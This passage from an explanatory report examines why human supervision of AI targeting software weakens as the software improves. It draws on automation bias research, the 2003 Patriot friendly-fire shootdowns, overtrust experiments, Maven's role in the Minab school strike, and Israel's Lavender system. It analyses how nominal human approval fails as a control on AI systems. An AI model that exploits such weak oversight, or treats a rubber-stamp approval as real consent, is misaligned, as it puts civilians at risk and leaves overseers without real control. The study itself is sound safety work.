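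The hurricane center's practice of scoring the machine and the person separately would be the easiest for armies to copy. Separate scores let the center see within one season how good the new model was, and in 2026 it added the model to some of the blends its forecasters use. An army could run a weapon's targeting software silently beside its analysts, with no power to fire, and record what each would have attacked. Whenever it later learned what a possible target, such as a truck, had really been, it could score both.

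## Why does human supervision get harder as the machine improves?

The distracted Ford driver in San Antonio was supervising a machine, a job psychologists distrusted long before cars could steer themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this job in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. The operator must then handle the rarest and strangest situations with less practice than before and less idea of what has been going on. Bainbridge saw this as a paradox, because only someone already running the process could do the task that automation leaves to people.

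This makes the break-even condition harder to meet. Reviewers have to get better at telling wrong calls from correct ones as the machine improves, but Bainbridge gives several reasons to expect them to get worse.

She had in mind an operator who watches a machine run, which in targeting means a human on the loop. If an analyst must approve each attack but 999 in every 1,000 proposals are right, approving them becomes much like watching, even though no attack happens without the analyst's approval.

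### What happens to the supervisor

Suppose software proposes 50 strikes on launchers a day. If one in ten is wrong, the analyst meets five mistakes a day and expects them. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she meets a mistake about every 20 days, and if three analysts share the work, each meets one about every two months. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. (An analyst with 50 proposals a day is busier than the people in those experiments, so the half-hour limit may not apply to her directly.)

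People also come to trust a machine with a good record. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, distinguishes two kinds of error that result from too much trust. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a crane truck because the software labeled it a launcher, and an error of omission by overlooking a bus because the software drew no box around it. In experiments that Coco cites, people with an automated aid did better than unaided people when the aid worked and worse when it failed, even though they could have ignored it. The tendency to trust too much is stronger with more reliable systems. Much of this trust is sensible, since a machine that has been right 500 times in a row will probably be right again, but it doesn't help anyone notice when the machine is wrong.

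People don't always overtrust machines. Coco also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly disbelieved a warning system that had apparently detected American missiles.

Supervisors' skills also fade. An analyst who spent years identifying vehicles in raw video can probably tell when a label looks odd, but a successor who has only seen labeled video may not. Bainbridge noticed the same problem in automated plants, where the first supervisors relied on skills they had learned by running the process by hand, which later generations would never acquire. Even experts get worse without practice, and taking over demands more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. It also takes time to understand the current situation. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who must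 step in within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

The screen can make this worse if it shows a conclusion without the evidence. The software is meant to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, so a person can't follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if an army installs the software because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is strange to rely on that judgment to decide which results to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That description is too strong when the supervisor knows something the machine doesn't, like the officer who hears that a construction company is moving cranes.

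She adds that for a person to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. Displays that explain the software's output partly address this problem, but Puscas (2022) warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that they also bring complications that can weaken control.

Better software also finds targets faster, so commanders who want to act on them all will push their staff to keep up. Bainbridge writes that people solve problems impressively well without time pressure, but less well with it. Coco says that overtrust is more common when people have to do other tasks while monitoring a machine. But a 1972 study that Bainbridge quotes found that operators let the computer make most of the assignments when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when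 they were busy. Haste can therefore lead to careless overrides as well as careless approvals.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

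The first was a British Tornado, which was descending toward its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the descending jet met them.

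The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that sends a signal to which friendly aircraft reply, and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The battery couldn't try a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighboring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

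If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little training time on false alarms. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew had followed the rules, but it also faulted the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes and the planning of flight routes.

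Automation bias, the explanation people often give, only partly fits this case. The crew did make a check, but they never received most of the evidence that could have contradicted the screen. A more skeptical crew in the same van would also have had little to check the screen against, and could have done little except wait while a missile seemed to approach.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before anyone fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On April 2, he writes, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. He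 didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command center, which recorded it as one. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. These reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the center ordered the launch. In this version, the error is the same double-counting that misled the radiologists, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software provide much weaker confirmation than two independent sources.

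Crews had some warning that the tracks could be false. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, who said that operators saw apparent incoming missiles that turned out to be friendly aircraft or nothing.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against allied aircraft, so 18 percent were wrong. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, points out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile, even a very low error rate per flight makes a large share of the engagements wrong.

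The board said Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control. It also said the main IFF system had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces much of the blame to problems that began years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills, did not include this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. In an earlier briefing, the Army had said that some of the skills officers needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied" during 12 years of training focused on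 ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Ding (2024) argues that procurement officials' and contractors' decisions about software development were central to the accidents. This is compatible with the other findings, because the crews made the last decision in a system that others had designed so that the crews would rarely disagree with it.

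After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. That prevented further mistakes, but it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, since, as Hawley notes, they often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission.

### Experiments on decisions to shoot

Accidents can't show how often people give way to a machine, since nobody investigates the decisions that turn out well. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured it in a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Each trial went like this:

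1. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies.
2. One image came back without its symbol, and they said which it had been.
3. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, at random.
4. They answered again, then fired a missile or withdrew.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but only 53.8 percent of their answers were right after the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants who kept their answer became more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

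The participants had some sense of which of their answers were likely to be wrong, so they weren't simply obeying the robot, but this wasn't enough to make up for its useless advice. If their first answers were about as accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed as in the others, the figures imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. Participants were more likely to change their minds if they thought the robot was more intelligent, or if they had first answered "enemy" rather than "ally".

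The experiment was not meant to copy real targeting. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. They also relied on fading memory, whereas an analyst can usually replay the video. The experiment shows how much people will defer to an AI they know nothing about, but they would treat one with a long record differently.

People seem to use an identification aid better when they know how reliable it is. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 participants a simulated task with an imperfect aid. Such an aid identifies friendly soldiers by their working transponders, so "unknown" may mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. The half of the participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their readiness to shoot to its reliability more appropriately than the others did. In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust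 guns that tell them where to shoot*, Jamieson says that an aid doesn't have to be perfect and that researchers could instead work on telling soldiers how reliable it is.

People's general knowledge of AI may also matter. Horowitz and Kahn reported in 2024 on an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course might make them worse supervisors. But the respondents were members of the public, and people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in other ways too.

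A more recent field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, suggests that people defer less readily than the drone experiment implied. Participants faced military dilemmas with advice from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following it blindly. The results may differ because people can accept that a computer sees better than they do without accepting that it knows what is right. If so, an analyst might resist advice about how many bystanders a strike may kill and still accept the label "launcher", even though the rest of the decision depends on it. Participants may also have deferred more than they admitted, since the field study relied on their own explanations, while Holbrook and colleagues counted changed answers.

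### Sharkey's levels of control

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* ranks ways of controlling weapons by how much real thinking they leave to a person. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote the guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
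| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

The ranking rests on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People thinking automatically jump to a conclusion, suppress doubt, invent a story that fits and overlook missing evidence. For example, someone who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may be sure the rakes are rifles. Deliberate thinking can correct this, but stress or a rushed decision easily disrupts it. At level 1 the person has to deliberate to reach an answer, whereas at level 3 the machine supplies one and the person tends to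 accept it automatically.

Sharkey supports this with an experiment by Mary Cummings, which tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. But an army also needs to know how accurate they were when it was right. If the computer is rarely wrong, a level 3 operator who does worse in those cases may still make fewer errors overall than an officer at level 1. The naval officers who misjudged approaching aircraft in 1993 also had time to deliberate, but they still neglected base rates.

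The verdict on level 3 is striking because level 3 is what most people mean by a human in the loop. Only level 4 puts the person on the loop, and Sharkey illustrates it with the Patriot shootdowns, which don't fit very well. According to the British inquiry, the crew that hit the Tornado launched the missile themselves, which sounds more like approval than a failure to veto. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the officer did not know that he was starting an attack, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 matters only to someone who knows which level the system is in.

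Sharkey acknowledges a weakness in level 2. If the program ranks its list, a busy person will tend to take the top entry, which turns level 2 into level 3. In his scheme, the person's time, attention and knowledge of the target area protect civilians more than how the options are presented.

### Which remedies work?

The best-known remedy is to have analysts commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did this, and still switched to the machine's answer in most disagreements. A first answer is no protection if the analyst is free to change it. It could still be useful if any disagreement sent the case to a second analyst, who would look at the truck without knowing either answer. It would also give the army a record of the analyst's and the machine's independent answers.

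Independent sources of information have better support, though mostly from accident reports and medicine. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognize the Tornado as friendly. The radiologists became more accurate when they saw a patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. But a source must actually be independent. A second Patriot battery was not, and neither is an intelligence report whose author relied on the same video.

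The army could test analysts by planting known errors, such as a crane truck labeled as a launcher, among the real proposals. If an analyst handled 50 proposals a day and 2 percent were planted, she would have one error to find every day instead of one every few weeks. Because the army would know what each planted truck was, it could tell her at once whether she was right, which is feedback she seldom gets from real strikes.

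Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer that is made to fail more often to keep them alert. Planted test cases might avoid this if analysts know that some cases are planted and learn afterward which ones they were. An army would have to ensure that a planted target never reaches a weapon. Analysts could also learn to spot planted cases without getting better at catching real errors, so the army would have to test for that separately.

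Another remedy is to train people on the machine's failures. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board mainly wanted a better IFF system, a fuller shared picture of the airspace and more control for operators, but it also recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But by Hawley's account, crews still shot down friendly aircraft far too often in a 2006 test of upgraded software. He reported in 2017 that such incidents still happened, especially when a test went off script.

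This is evidence against the training that crews received, which Hawley considered badly done in 2006 and still too short in 2017. It is weaker evidence against the longer, more demanding training he wanted. Even that training would face a limit that Bainbridge identified. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so crews have to learn general strategies for unfamiliar situations. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. An army that buys automation to save on personnel may therefore still have to invest heavily in training its operators.

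Most research on monitoring supports limiting the workload, although the evidence comes from industrial plants, cockpits and laboratories. Analysts could work short turns at the screen, with a cap on approvals per hour, and spend some of each shift identifying vehicles without the software. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. More help from the machine does not always improve performance. In one experiment she cites, people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In another, an autopilot helped in a complicated cockpit task but not in a simple one. A cap on approvals also limits how many attacks an army can make, so commanders will be tempted to lift it when the analysts are busiest.

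### Tight limits instead of a nominal supervisor

These findings can also support the case for autonomous weapons. If people can't stay alert for rare errors, lose the skills to recognize them and tend to accept what the screen shows, then requiring them to approve each attack may protect nobody. An army might do better to confine a weapon to a small area, a short time and a type of target that is hard to confuse with anything else, because those limits don't depend on the operator staying alert.

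In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) says that relying on a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security". In her example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the angle better and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. She wants armed forces to use their unusual control over training, testing and procedures to make human-machine teams work, and doesn't conclude that they should remove people from targeting.

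Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for such a job would be. He accepts near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks because they could overwhelm close human control. Bainbridge similarly writes that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. But she adds that nobody should build an industrial plant if no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

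That condition limits the argument for autonomy. A catapult launch is the same task every time, so the Navy can measure how well the computer does it. Patriot's errors began with the machine's classifications, so removing the crew would not have corrected them. Poor supervision is therefore a reason to expect little from the person, but it doesn't prove that the machine does better alone.

A nominal supervisor also does harm by making a weak machine look acceptable. Hawley found that people involved in Patriot's development had assumed operators would compensate for its known trouble telling aircraft from missiles, and that no test had checked this assumption. The Ford's designers similarly relied on the driver to handle stationary cars. Directive 3000.09 even rewards this practice, because autonomous weapons must pass a senior review that weapons needing an operator to select each target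 do not. A stricter rule would require testing the weapon without supervision, then credit supervision only with the errors that ordinary crews caught in trials during an ordinary shift.

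## How have people used AI targeting support in recent wars?

No army seems to have published trials like that. Outsiders know about AI-assisted targeting mostly from official testimony, leaks and reporting on particular strikes. These sources provide a good deal of information on the United States, some disputed reporting on Israel, and little on Britain beyond its plans.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching such video. Maven's software was supposed to scan it for them and flag anything of interest.

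The current version, the Maven Smart System, comes from the data company Palantir. It combines drone, radar, satellite and text data on one screen and recommends targets. According to The Decoder, it included Anthropic's AI model Claude when the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. It is a decision-support system, so a person is still supposed to decide on each attack.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven got less than 30 percent right. These figures don't separate false alarms from missed objects, so we can't use them to estimate how many wrongful engagements Maven's labels would cause. The software has probably improved a lot since then. Stanley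 told Congress that advanced AI can sift through large datasets faster than any analyst, and often more accurately, but he gave no error rate.

If the 2024 figures still held, human review would be easy to justify, because analysts judging on their own would be right 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the machine.

Maven's effect on staffing and speed has been much larger. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emily Probasco of Georgetown University described a US Army corps that used Maven in exercises. About 20 people roughly matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to attack or dismiss a target. If all 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

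Stanley said Maven and a related data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. That averages more than 170 a day over the 75 days between the start of the war and his testimony. He said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", but also that coordinating targeting in the region now took hours instead of weeks. He was probably describing different steps, and neither figure measures how long a person looked at each target.

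### A vehicle in Barisha

Better detection can lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. In 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria, with most of their surveillance pointed at it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

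If the survivor is right, Maven found a real vehicle and the attack was still wrongful. Software that gets better at detecting vehicles at night, but not at working out who is in them, will show commanders more vehicles whose occupants they can't identify.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017. It is unclear whether Maven contributed to the increase, because the military has not disclosed which strikes used it and the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year.

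### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to KEYT.

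Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command, which ran the war, in April. By late October the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a release date, and officials reportedly wanted to wait until after the November elections, as Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) describes. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. By their accounts and the satellite images, the error went through several stages:

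1. *The site changed.* Images from 2013 show the school complex inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Prospect. The school had separate entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth shows a play area from 2017, as a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found.
2. *The database stayed the same.* Some analysts noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed a Guard Corps facility, writes Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that others missed an analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information.
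3. *Staff skipped a check.* The target-development software carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
4. *Maven recommended the site.* Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes relays them, said Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.
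5. *No specialist looked for civilians.* Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site and linked this partly to staff cuts. By July, Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such outdated intelligence violated the duty under the law of armed conflict to take all feasible precautions. That seems hard to dispute if the leaks are accurate, because anyone could have seen the play area online.

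### Was the AI at fault?

Officials have mostly blamed people for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign did so in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Futurism reports that officials told the New York Times in March that the bombing was "human error", regardless of what the inquiry found about the software. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

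Bloomberg's account gives the software a larger role than other accounts do, but it doesn't contradict them on the main point. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. The wrong label was in the database before Maven used it, and Maven passed the error on to people who had roughly 1,000 suggested targets to deal with on the first day.

Calling this human error "whatever the inquiry found" may settle who is responsible, but it doesn't explain what happened. On that view, every bad strike a person approved is human error, so no investigation could find fault with the software.

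Better perception could have prevented the strike on the school with or without a person making the decision, so Peter Asaro's reply to the humanitarian argument applies well here. A weapon without a human in the loop would also have attacked the school if it took its targets from the same database, though one with a camera that recognized playgrounds might have turned away in the last seconds. The same recognition software, run on satellite images months earlier, could have shown an analyst that the record was out of date, and she would have had time to check.

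The human check failed largely because it relied on the same wrong record as the machine. *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, warns that this kind of oversight may be "illusory". Independent evidence existed at Minab, but either it never reached the people who approved the strike or they didn't look at it.

We can't tell from the Minab strike how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong. The error became public because it killed more than a hundred children in a building that journalists could examine in satellite images. The Pentagon has not said how many of the other roughly 13,000 targets were misidentified, and in many cases it may not know.

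### The hearing of September 2026

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions. This was very probably the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission's five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics center and a governance institute, and none spoke for the Pentagon.

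The witnesses' warning is consistent with Minab, where people apparently approved the strike and their approval made no difference. Noel Sharkey similarly considers approving a machine's chosen target too weak a form of control. But the witnesses were warning about approval as armies practice it, which is a different task from having to compare every site with a recent satellite image.

### Lavender

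The commission also put into its record an article by Yuval Abraham about Lavender, an Israeli system, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told Abraham that Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as membership of a chat group with a known militant. They said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

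The officers said staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 10 percent wrong. The army then let officers rely on Lavender's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. Checking that each target was male would catch hardly any of these errors, since most of the names were presumably men's, so the list would stay about as accurate as the machine made it. If the officers' account is right, Lavender is better evidence about letting software choose targets than about what an attentive reviewer adds.

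The Israeli army rejects this account. It has said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system the officers described is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly right, since the officers were describing what they did rather than what the rules required. Outsiders can't tell how often analysts made the required checks.

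The army's use of AI to speed up targeting is less disputed. An interviewee in Responsible Statecraft points out that the army itself acknowledges it. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeats its earlier finding that the army's digital tools put civilians at risk because they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The humanitarian argument also applies poorly to Lavender, because it is mostly about machines that see better. A sharper camera can distinguish a crane truck from a launcher, but membership of an armed group usually isn't visible, particularly when the person is at home. Lavender inferred membership from data about people's lives. One officer told Abraham that the number of militants kept changing with the army's threshold for counting someone as a militant. Better sensors would not determine what that threshold should be.

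### Britain's plans

Britain is still building its targeting systems. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, it promised a "Digital Targeting Web" by 2027 to link sensors and weapons so that forces can choose and strike targets faster. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording does not require a person to approve each attack.

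*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the London charity Action on Armed Violence, criticizes Britain's plans over human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The missing records would be a serious problem even if the plans were otherwise sound, because the ministry would need them to tell whether new software had made its strikes more accurate.

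### More checking or more targets

Software that sorts through video and intelligence reports saves analysts time, which an army can use to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

Suppose a targeting staff has 50 hours of analyst time a day. Before it gets new software, it makes 100 attacks a day and spends 30 minutes checking each, and 10 percent of the attacks are wrongful engagements. (All these figures are invented.)

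| | Attacks per day | Checking time per attack | Error rate | Wrongful engagements | Lawful targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 100 | 30 minutes | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| New software, same pace | 100 | 30 minutes | 4% | 4 | 96 |
| New software, triple pace | 300 | 10 minutes | 5% | 15 | 285 |

In the last row, the error rate has halved but the number of attacks has tripled, so wrongful engagements rise from 10 to 15. At a 5 percent error rate, the army could make up to 200 attacks a day without wrongly hitting more targets than under the old process.

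Speed looks easier to defend if the army has a fixed list of 285 lawful targets and stops when it has hit them all. The old process would need about 317 attacks to do this, 32 of them wrongful. The triple-pace process would finish in a single day with 15 wrongful attacks. The careful process would reduce that to about 12 but take three days, and a launcher that survives two more days might fire on a city.

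Much depends on whether an army stops once it has attacked every target on its list. The limited evidence suggests that armies add targets instead. Stanley told Congress that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people", which implies that a shortage of analysts used to limit the number of attacks. He now wants to increase the number of people using these systems from about 50,000 to more than three million. In Gaza, lowering the threshold for counting someone as a militant would have immediately added names to the list. The added targets are also likely to be worse, because an army that starts with its surest and most valuable targets has only doubtful and minor ones left.

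After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could prevent another Minab if the software compares old records with new images. It would do little if the software only searches the same databases faster, or if Central Command treats it as a reason to do without the specialists who used to look for civilians.

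The army would face the same choice with full autonomy. It could use better perception to make attacks more careful, by requiring a higher score before a weapon attacks or having the weapon circle for a second look from another angle. Or it could launch more weapons, or send them into busier places where it would not have trusted the old ones. Suppose removing the analysts cut the error rate in the example to 3 percent, and the army then made 1,000 attacks a day. Thirty of those attacks would be wrongful, twice as many as with the hurried analysts.

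If a human-machine team has 50 hours of analyst time a day and must spend at least 30 minutes on each target, the army can make at most 100 attacks a day, provided that commanders enforce the minimum. Without analysts, only the supply of weapons and any cap commanders set would limit the number of attacks.

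## Which parts of the targeting cycle suit machines, and which need human judgment?

An army with 50 hours of analyst time a day must also decide where in the targeting cycle to use it. Analysts could spend every hour approving attacks at the end of the cycle, or spend some hours earlier, checking records or learning what is normal in a town. Engineers who divide work between people and machines have faced the same choice since the 1950s.

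### Theories of dividing tasks

In 1951, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each did better, as part of a study of air traffic control. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognizing patterns, improvising, remembering relevant facts for a long time, generalizing from cases, and using judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, calculating, and handling many tasks at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration still cites the list, according to the design consultancy Human Factors International.

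*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* discusses a common criticism that the list is outdated. Armies now buy software to detect signals, recognize patterns and remember facts, which are three of the six things people were supposed to do better than machines. Judgment, another of the six, has been seen as a human strength for longer, perhaps because the list defines it so vaguely.

Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) object in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* that such lists focus on human shortcomings and lead designers to compensate for them. Their own "Un-Fitts list" emphasizes what people must do for machines, above all keeping them up to date as the world changes. Software trained to recognize launchers will keep finding them after a ceasefire begins unless someone updates it.

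*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into gathering information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, whereas lists that divide tasks between people and machines assign each task wholly to one side. Because automation changes what the remaining people do, designers should first ask how a given level affects those people's performance, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

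Here are rough ratings for three systems:

| System | Gathering information | Analyzing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper crew watching raw video | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Maven Smart System | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | High | High | High | High |

The Reaper crew and Maven's users both count as "in the loop" because a person approves each attack. But Maven's users get most of what they know about a target from the software, so their decision depends heavily on what the two columns to its left describe.

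### A pickup truck beside a clinic

Suppose a drone is watching a contested town. A pickup truck stops beside a small clinic, and four men with rifles get out. The software correctly labels the truck, the men, the rifles and the building, but these labels don't establish whether an attack is permitted.

If the men are enemy fighters on their way to an ambush, they are lawful targets. But they could be the clinic's guards, since the law allows medical units to have guards with light weapons. They could be civilian villagers who carry rifles because of bandits, whom an attacker may target only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Or they may be fighters who have brought in a wounded comrade. He is protected once his wounds have put him out of the fight, though the others may not be.

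A person's actions can matter more than their appearance in determining whether they are a lawful target. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes how, when he was a US Army Ranger, a young girl spotted for the enemy near his team's position. He writes that the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants, so her participation made her a lawful target. Even a perfect software estimate of her age would not have settled her legal status.

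Even if the four men are fighters, someone has to decide whether stopping them justifies the danger to the patients, and whether to wait. In ten minutes the truck may be on an empty road, where a strike would endanger no one else, or it may have reached the attacker's own troops.

### From find to assess

Information can get lost or distorted as it passes from one step of the targeting cycle to the next. Larry Lewis gives several examples in a 2018 report published by CNA, a nonprofit research organization that studies US military operations.

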